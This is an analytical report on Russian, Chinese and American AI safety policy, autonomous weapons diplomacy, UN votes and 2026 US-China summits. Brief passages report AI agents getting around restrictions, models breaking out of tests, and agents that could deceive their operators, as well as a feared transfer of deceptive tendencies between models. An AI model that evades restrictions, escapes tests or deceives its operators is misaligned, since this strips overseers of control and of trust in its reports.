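On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). He also spoke of threats that are hard to predict, said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised to share Russian know-how, according to Firstpost. People who cite the first remark as proof of Russian ambition usually leave out the others.

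Nine years later he told the conference that this no longer held: "Simply possessing even the latest generation of artificial intelligence no longer guarantees technological superiority" (translation by Pravda.ru, 2026). He said the leaders would be those who get people and autonomous systems to work together well and reorganise management, production and social services around them. Many economists would agree that a technology is worth little until people use it. But the new position also suits a president whose country lacks the latest generation, because it shifts the competition to adoption, where Russia stands a better chance.

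#### Foreign models and foreign values

Putin argued that Russia needs sovereign models so that it never again ends up in a position where someone presses a "button" and everything stops working, or where software secretly serves somebody else's interests. By "again" he meant the foreign suppliers who left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The fear of being cut off is reasonable, because a hospital or bank that runs on a foreign company's model can lose access to it overnight.

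Putin's second argument was about values. According to Vedomosti's *Каким Владимир Путин видит правовое регулирование сферы ИИ* (2026), he said that scientists had confirmed subliminal learning, in which one language model passes its traits and preferences to another of similar architecture through data. He concluded that a model trained on foreign values "subtly prompts" millions of users with them and shapes their minds.

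The conclusion doesn't follow from the research. Subliminal learning happens when one model trains on another's output, so it isn't evidence about whether a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe will adopt its political views. Models can influence people's opinions by other means, as the Chinese regulator also assumes. But the finding undermines Russia's own category of national models. Some Russian developers build on foreign open models, as T-Bank did with Alibaba's Qwen, and their models could inherit traits that no inspection of the training data would reveal. AI safety researchers have a similar worry, that a model could pass on a tendency to deceive.

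Putin proposed mostly industrial remedies. He wants institutions to digitise more reliable Russian data, phones to offer a choice of AI applications instead of a single preinstalled one, and the government to create demand for domestic models. He also said Russia should set its own requirements for the "safety, quality and behavior" of its models, according to Sputnik's English-language report *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He did not say what the safety requirements should be.

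#### What agents may not do alone

Putin came closest to addressing loss of control when he discussed AI agents. According to TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*, he asked officials to define the steps that agents may not take without human supervision, and warned that agents are becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and are getting around some restrictions, or trying to.

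Putin's description of agents evading restrictions is more concrete than anything Xi Jinping has said in public about loss of control, because engineers have observed this behaviour. But if agents evade restrictions, the list of forbidden steps he proposed will not stop them unless someone tests whether it works and builds barriers that the agents can't remove. TC260's latest framework at least recommends some barriers of this kind, such as limited permissions. Putin's own proposals were legal and commercial rules for contracts that agents conclude and for systems in which one agent assigns tasks to others.

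He also suggested liability insurance to cover AI errors, for both developers and the companies that use their systems. This could help, since insurers have a reason to ask for tests before setting a price. Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses, such as when an AI agent orders the wrong goods. Insurers have no claims history they can use to price a rare disaster, and they might not be able to pay for one.

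Kommersant reported that digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance, an industry group, are to agree on the rules and propose them to the government. Sber will be represented in several capacities because it is a bank, a developer and a founder of the Alliance. Lawmakers have already made considerable changes this year after companies complained.

#### Cyberattacks and the limits of prohibition

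Putin said that specialists call October 2026 "black October" because of a sharp rise in cyberattacks using AI. Life.ru reported that the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, had earlier used the phrase about attacks on Russian information systems and said that AI had made it much easier to find software flaws. Neither statement came with independent figures. The concern matches American and Chinese ones, and such cyberattacks are probably the kind of AI misuse that Russian officials take most seriously.

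Yet he rejected strong restrictions. He said the country must protect its infrastructure but should not impose "excessive bans" or try to block technologies, which he considers impossible. He also said that no ban would stop employees from using chatbots, some of them foreign, without their employer's permission. This "shadow" use endangers personal data and trade secrets. He wants more investment in ready-made AI products, and he wants companies to reorganise their work around AI instead of just automating old routines.

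The AI commission will now draft a national action plan and an updated strategy. The original strategy ran until 2030. TASS reports that Putin proposed extending it to 2036, but Sputnik reports that it already runs until then.

He had called for international rules on AI at an earlier meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club and said that people must make the final decisions, according to Life.ru. This sounds similar to Xi's "human control", although Russia has voted against United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons.

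### Who writes about catastrophe in Russia

Searches in Russian for work on loss of control or catastrophic AI risk turn up mainly articles by lawyers about regulation. *Правовые аспекты искусственного интеллекта в обеспечении национальной безопасности* ("Legal aspects of AI in ensuring national security"), by Anna Zharova (2025) of the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences, is typical. Its keywords include trusted technologies, information security, non-discrimination and conformity assessment, all of which fit within a state's existing ideas of security and rights. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), who all work for Sberbank (Sber), analyse how Russia regulates AI in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*

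One exception is Alexey Turchin, who has written about human extinction for many years, in Russian and English, and has classified the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. But he has no position comparable to Zeng Yi's or Andrew Yao's. No Russian computer scientist of their rank is known for telling the country's leaders that AI might end humanity, and Russia has no paper like CAICT's, which ranks loss of control against other dangers.

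One shouldn't make too much of this silence. Russian engineers may work on the control of autonomous systems under other names, such as reliability or trusted AI, and military research would be secret. Wartime censorship also discourages experts from criticising state plans. Still, in China the phrase about human control appears to have moved from a committee of scholars to Xi. It is hard to find anyone in Russia who could start such a process, which makes it more likely that Putin's remark about cunning agents came from the year's news.

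### Russia on the five questions

| Question | Russia |
|---|---|
| Is AI safety named separately? | As one principle among several in the strategy and the law, where it mostly means the security of people, society and the state |
| Does it cover risks from the system itself? | In the 2021 ethics code and in Putin's remarks on agents; not among the principles of the 2026 law |
| Does an institution have it as its job? | No; the AI commission promotes adoption, and the institute chosen to examine models will check law and culture |
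| Is there a binding duty? | On data location and traditional values for models that want privileged status; none known to test for dangerous capabilities |
| Are tests run and acted on? | From March 2027 a failed review could cost a developer state support, but would not keep the model off the market |

Russia's approach to AI safety is weaker than China's on every point of comparison, and weaker than that of the American states on the last three. The gap with China is smallest on binding tests for dangerous capabilities, which neither country has, and widest in expert writing and voluntary testing.

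### Chips, people and money

This is partly because Russia builds no frontier models. The United States and its allies have barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, so Russian developers depend on old stock, smuggled goods and whatever China will sell them. The revised strategy set a target of 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) of supercomputing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. An exaflop equals between 1,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, while the largest American clusters passed 100,000 such chips in 2024.

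Russia is also short of workers. Shadayev told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 technology workers, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. The strategy aimed to increase the number of AI graduates from about 3,000 to 15,500 a year by 2030. Putin told the conference that AI could help make up for a shrinking workforce, which gives him another reason to want it adopted widely and quickly.

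He said that some countries invest far more than Russia, though he called Russian specialists competitive. He also said that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive and might never make a profit, which could endanger the banks that lend to their developers. Russia's main advantage is energy, especially nuclear power, and he wants private investors to help build data centres. Regnum reported that he wants them near existing power stations. The war complicates this because it competes for the same budget, and because Ukrainian drones have repeatedly hit Russian energy sites and a large data centre beside a power station is hard to hide.

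These limits help to explain why Russian officials think of safety as independence, and consider a model unsafe if someone in the United States or China can change it. American laboratories may worry that their next model will break out of a test, as some models have since 2026, but Russian officials are more likely to have seen a factory stop because a foreign supplier withdrew its software.

Independence protects against dangers such as sabotage, sudden withdrawal and hidden functions. It does not protect against a model that misbehaves by itself, because a domestic agent can deceive its operators as easily as a foreign one. The policy may even increase that risk, because a state that reserves important uses for two or three domestic developers, and needs their models in service quickly, will find it hard to reject one that fails a test. Russian developers would also lose contact with foreign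 evaluators who might have noticed the fault.

A Russian official could argue that the most dangerous models will appear first in the United States or China, and that Russia can copy whatever safeguards work there. That is a sensible use of scarce money as long as the dangerous models stay abroad, but open-weight releases make the approach less safe because anyone in Russia can download a capable Chinese model. The 2026 law lets a company turn such a model into a national one after a review of its values, which takes place before anyone has checked what the model can do.

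## Military doctrine and votes on autonomous weapons

Many rules and reports on AI safety, including Russia's ethics code and the World Internet Conference report, do not cover the armed forces. Defence ministries set their own limits on military AI. For over a decade, governments have argued mainly about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them.

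Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

### What the three armed forces want from AI

Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentized" (智能化), with AI helping commanders decide faster and directing large numbers of unmanned vehicles. The 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. At the 2022 Party Congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) openly states that autonomy makes forces less dependent on people, helps weapons adapt to complex surroundings and improves their chances of survival.

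American plans put more stress on speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to make the armed forces "AI-first". He wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Six months earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended research on AI control. Chinese military documents have no equally frank statement about whether speed or alignment should take priority.

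Russia's priorities come from the war in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can recognise a target by itself can still complete its attack after losing contact. Russian commanders need such drones now, so they have little reason to accept a rule that a person must approve each strike. In December 2024 the Russian defence ministry announced plans for a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems.

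### China's narrow ban

Since 2018 China has supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, which makes it look more restrictive than the United States or Russia, but the ban would not cover developing or producing them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) therefore lists China among 40 countries in favour of new law with the note "on use only". Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, pointed out at the time that China's air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day that its diplomats announced support for a ban.

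In their 2022 working paper, the diplomats divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. They listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The examples on the right show how easily a weapon could fall outside each description.

| Characteristic | What it means in the Chinese proposal | A weapon that would not have it |
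|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | A drone that only jams radios |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A drone whose operator approves the target |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A drone with a working abort command |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A drone programmed to attack only tanks |
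| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | A drone whose software stays the same after launch |

The diplomats suggested a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis published at the US Military Academy, also interprets the criteria as requiring a weapon to meet all five. The ban would not cover a drone that searches an area for tanks and destroys any it finds without human approval, even if nobody could recall it. The drone is lethal and autonomous, but it distinguishes tanks from other objects and its software doesn't change.

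Probably no army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it would attack the army's own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. A weapon that kills regardless of target is already illegal under humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The ban would therefore restrict China very little. Several European countries, including France and Germany, proposed a simpler test in the same year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, they wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whether or not the weapons could learn or killed indiscriminately.

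Chinese delegates reject the criticism that their definition is narrow. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed some of them. The delegates thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. They cited the protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before any army used them widely. This is a fair argument for an early ban on weapons without oversight, but not for limiting the ban to those that also kill indiscriminately and change their own abilities.

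The rules for acceptable weapons sound stricter. These weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The tank-hunting drone would fail this test if nobody could recall it, but it would not fall into the prohibited class either. The diplomats did not say what should happen to weapons that fit neither description. They also left each country to choose its own regulations and warned that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence.

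Two of the five characteristics come close to loss of control: nobody can stop the weapon, and its abilities grow beyond what people expect. Chinese diplomats thus described this danger to other governments four years before Xi spoke of it publicly in connection with AI. However, their proposal would not prohibit a weapon solely because it escapes human control.

### The 2025 white paper and doubts among military scholars

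The State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the paper calls for keeping weapons under human control, "safe, reliable and controllable military applications", and ways to check quality and respond to risks. It also repeats China's promise not to join an AI arms race. The wording resembles that of Xi's speeches about civilian AI, and the newsletter's summary mentions no weapon that China would give up.

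The white paper says that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses, are "increasingly prominent". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, this appears to be the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight the problem. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention dangers from AI. The newsletter suggests that officials may have singled out chemistry to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

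Chinese military scholars are more candid about the risks. In 2024 CSET published a study of 59 Chinese-language articles by officers and defence experts, many of whom doubted that AI systems were reliable enough for combat. They worried that commanders could not understand why a system recommended an attack, that an enemy could deceive it with false data, and that a mistake could escalate a conflict. In July 2025 contributors to PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and called for research on the ethics and law of using them.

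These writings are good evidence that Chinese officers see unreliable AI as a military problem. The Party also has a political reason to dislike weapons that act without orders, because it insists on absolute command of the army. But a scholar who says a system is not yet reliable is often asking for better engineering, so the same article can support both limiting autonomous weapons now and increasing their budgets later.

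### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify what is appropriate for each weapon and situation, or require a person to approve each target.

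The directive has more content on procedure.

1. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, senior officials must review the plan. They check, among other things, that the weapon can finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask for instructions.
2. Engineers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. They must reduce both the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended attack.
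3. Senior officials review the weapon again before the armed forces receive it.

Some weapons are exempt from these senior reviews, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive a review for urgent military need.

The American directive is more useful than the Chinese working paper for judging whether a particular weapon is safe, because it sets out what named officials must check and when. It binds the Pentagon, while the working paper was a proposal to other states and shows little about how the Chinese army approves its own weapons. But the Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it without asking Congress, and the public seldom learns which weapons have been reviewed.

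The Pentagon has also tried to remove AI companies' limits on how their models are used. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The dispute led the Pentagon to try to label the company a security risk. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but officials still wanted the contract to permit them and relied on the directive to provide the limits that Anthropic sought.

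### Russia's argument that existing law is enough

Russia opposes any new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its main recent statement is a 2022 working paper on how international law applies to them, included in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a catalogue by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In that working paper and one from 2019, Russian diplomats argued that humanitarian law already covers such weapons and that each state should decide how to control them. They also claimed that automated weapons can hit military targets more accurately than human operators and so harm fewer civilians.

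The claim about accuracy, which American officials have also made, could prove correct for some weapons, but it depends on tests that Russia does not publish. By contrast, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, warned that these systems struggle with context and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

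Russian diplomats also defined autonomous weapons narrowly, as fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. Ordnance means bombs, missiles and other munitions. A drone that flies into its target and explodes could count as a munition, so Russia might argue that some of the most common drones in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons, however they choose their targets.

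### How the three countries voted

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. States vote first in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The resolutions are not legally binding, and no country can veto them. The totals show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | China | United States | Russia |
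|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Vote usually in December | Abstained | Against | Against |

The 2023 committee result comes from the United Nations (2023), and the 2024 roll call from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Stop Killer Robots recorded the committee totals for 2024 and 2025 in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 figures are from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, which gives October as the date but doesn't name the stage. The committee normally meets in October.

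Only the United States changed its vote, perhaps partly because the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. By 2025 it was calling on the CCW's members to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

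But the change of government in Washington explains more. On the same day in December 2025, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. A country that objected only to a treaty could have accepted that resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American votes to the Trump administration's general view of advanced AI, and the White House has described its policy as a rejection of global governance.

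The United States opposed a treaty before Trump's second term. In December 2021, under Biden, the United States, Russia, India and Israel were the main countries that prevented negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. American diplomats proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. Biden's government opposed a treaty but was willing to vote for more discussion, while Trump's has opposed both at the United Nations.

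China neither opposed nor abstained on the 2025 resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. It has steadily abstained on autonomous weapons resolutions, probably partly because it prefers to keep the subject within the CCW, where it can block decisions. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons arranged talks in New York open to all states, and China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW's role "irreplaceable". The Straits Times reported another explanation from Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, who described a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" that lets China sound sympathetic to a ban without accepting one.

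A state can abstain or vote no for reasons other than wanting to use these weapons without restrictions. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024, probably because they fear Russia more than they fear autonomous weapons.

In December 2025 the Assembly also passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. A year earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's officials might accept that principle and still oppose a resolution demanding it.

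### The military AI summits

Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced legally non-binding principles for governments to endorse. The Netherlands hosted the first with South Korea's help. The principles cover all military AI, including software for planning and intelligence.

| Summit | Support for the final text | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
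| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed | Not invited |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The text in The Hague was a general call to action. In Seoul the hosts asked for more, including human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. China may have disliked the detail, or a process led by American allies. The nuclear clause was probably not the whole reason, because Xi agreed to much the same idea with Biden two months later. At A Coruña the United States also declined to endorse the text, and Reuters reported that attendees blamed strained relations with Europe, among other things. That text called for human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of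 command, and testing, all of which American policy already required. The refusal is therefore better evidence of Washington's attitude to international texts than of how it tests weapons.

### Bargaining in Geneva

In early September 2026, the CCW's expert group in Geneva agreed by consensus on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken the text. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026), American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

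At their five-yearly review conference, which opened on 16 November, the CCW's members then had to decide whether to begin negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to observers such as the European Union and civil society groups taking part. No other state supported the objection, according to IBTimes UK, but the delegates had to hold most of the week's talks informally behind closed doors.

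The United States proposed a five-year process to write non-binding guidelines. Seven countries, led by Austria, Brazil and Mexico among others, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. On 21 November the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. The mandate left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be half full or half empty.

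Diplomats distinguished Russia, which they accused of acting in bad faith, from the American delegates, who looked for wording that everyone could accept. China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least readiness to accept one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian.

These positions are hard to interpret because the talks require consensus. When Russia is certain to block a treaty, China can welcome one without saying which of its own weapons it would give up, and the United States can look constructive for the same reason. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Another diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing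 negotiations. Both could be right, since governments that are happy with a deadlock don't need to oppose negotiations openly. China's support for a treaty would be much more convincing if China dropped the requirement that a prohibited weapon have all five characteristics.

### What the armed forces build and use

In 2019 Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, wrote that the Chinese company Ziyan was offering foreign buyers an armed helicopter drone, the Blowfish A2. Ziyan advertised it as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously. Advertising may exaggerate, and a sale abroad doesn't show how China's own army would use the drone. But even if the drone can do what Ziyan advertised, China's proposed ban, written three years later, would still allow it as long as an operator could call it back.

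The American military uses software that recommends targets. The Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war in 2026, and Antena 3 reported that American forces used AI-based targeting systems. People remained responsible for the strikes. Directive 3000.09 does not count such software as an autonomous weapon, so it does not need the senior reviews. But people who have to decide quickly can end up doing little more than approving the software's recommendations. CSET reported in 2024 that the army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that about 20 people using the software could do work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. That may be enough time to confirm a radar station that analysts have watched for months,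 but it is hardly enough to find out who is inside a house.

Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone searches for and selects targets by itself, using a small computer with an American Nvidia chip. If so, the drone conflicts with Putin's statement that people must make the final decisions, although Russia could say that an operator decides when and where to send it. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has good reason to publicise such a weapon. In November 2026 experts cited by the news agency DPA said there was still no evidence that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons, IBTimes UK reported, while campaigners say that armies have already deployed some. Investigators can examine a captured drone to learn what its software is able to do. To prove that it chose a particular victim without an operator, they would also need its flight records,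 which are usually destroyed if the drone explodes on impact.

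## Summits and talks between the governments

China and the United States have both endorsed international statements on AI safety since 2023, but none of the statements they both endorsed is legally binding. Each government has also refused some statements that the other accepted, and the two often describe the same meeting differently, so these texts are still useful evidence of their views.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 safety report

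| Text | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Not invited |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | Joined the consensus |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | Joined the consensus |
| Statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | No part in it |
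| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Refused | Did not sign |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Backed | Declined | No part in it |

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. In their declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from frontier models, and mentioned problems of control as one possible cause. China endorsed this warning more than two years before Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo. Chinese officials also took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement.

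In 2024 the two countries also supported each other's resolutions in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese one called for helping developing countries build and use AI, and for a non-discriminatory business environment, in effect a complaint about American export controls. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Agreement was easy partly because neither resolution covers military AI or requires anything specific of developers.

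Direct talks between the United States and China went less well. On 14 May 2024 officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their first round of government talks devoted to AI. The American side sent technology specialists, while a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Joe Biden left office without a second round.

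Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, since no nuclear power is known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement also doesn't cover software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response, and a president with only minutes to decide may depend heavily on such software.

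At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The statement was mostly about access, jobs and energy, so China's signature isn't strong evidence that it was concerned about frontier risk.

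China then proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it wanted to base in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang called for it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, three days after the White House had told American officials, in its AI Action Plan, to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Xi promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders at a meeting in South Korea that autumn. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate national rules. A body with those aims would do little to prevent loss of control over AI unless its members also let it examine frontier models.

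The International AI Safety Report, a yearly scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. China was among about 30 countries and international organisations that backed the 2026 edition, while the United States, which had backed the first, declined. Backing the report involves little more than naming an expert to advise its writers. The two countries' records up to early 2026 therefore show that China was willing to join almost any general text on AI, while the United States had stopped doing so.

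### Two accounts of each summit in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The table compares what each side said afterwards.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Deals, and stable relations based on "fairness and reciprocity" | A new framework of "strategic stability" |
| Washington, September | An "SI Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents" and an agreement to use the term SI | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents"; nothing on the term |
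| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, both announced orally | Closer communication on AI safety risks, and AI always under human control |

#### Beijing

The May summit was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, and CSIS expected it to be the first of four meetings that year (*Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, 2026). Liu (2026) called its result "a mutually useful ambiguity" in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The White House emphasized practical deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House based the new relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had added "respect" before those two words.

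American officials also wrote that the leaders had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) pointed out that Chinese statements did not affirm this. An American report of an agreement with Xi therefore does not by itself show that China will acknowledge the agreement, and the same caution applies to Washington's later statements about military AI.

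#### Washington

Chinese and US officials prepared for the AI agreement during trade talks. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative in New York and discussed AI as well as trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent pressed for a channel for AI incidents in these meetings.

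The two governments then published lists of results that match closely on AI. Both announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says it will take place "in November 2026". The similar wording suggests that officials negotiated the text line by line, so China probably agreed to the channel and the dialogue.

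The two governments agreed less on what to call the technology. American officials wrote that both countries would use "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026). China's list has only "AI". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, a polite response that doesn't commit China to using it. The difference could cause confusion, since officials who took the American term literally might think the dialogue did not cover the agents already on sale.

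China's list ends with a promise that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. In the fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), American officials reported that Trump had argued for three-way nuclear arms talks with Russia and China, a proposal the Chinese list omits.

Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* noted. Yet it was Trump's government that had pressed for the communication channel, so his public remarks on AI risk do not reliably indicate what his officials will negotiate.

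#### Before Shenzhen

On 10 November two members of Trump's cabinet gave rather different impressions of the follow-up. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had held technical-level conversations and each side had heard the other's views. "We don't have anything to announce on it," he added, according to the news agency IANS. The same day Bessent told an audience in New York that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

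Exchanging methods for testing models before release would be a real advance on the Geneva talks. China's CAICT and America's CAISI both run such tests, so their staff would at least have concrete methods to compare.

#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Korea Times had understood the promised November exchange to be this meeting. If so, the two leaders had to divide their time between AI, trade, Taiwan and drugs.

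The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In the Chinese readout, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, 2026). The readout does not mention military decisions, so it does not confirm the agreement on human control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement released after the talks that included the agreement.

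Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately. China had accepted the nuclear version in writing two years earlier, and its 2025 white paper calls for keeping weapons under human control. But he may also have treated Xi's usual phrase about human control as a military promise. Because the agreement is unwritten, there is no text to check his account against, and either government can later deny that it covered a particular weapon.

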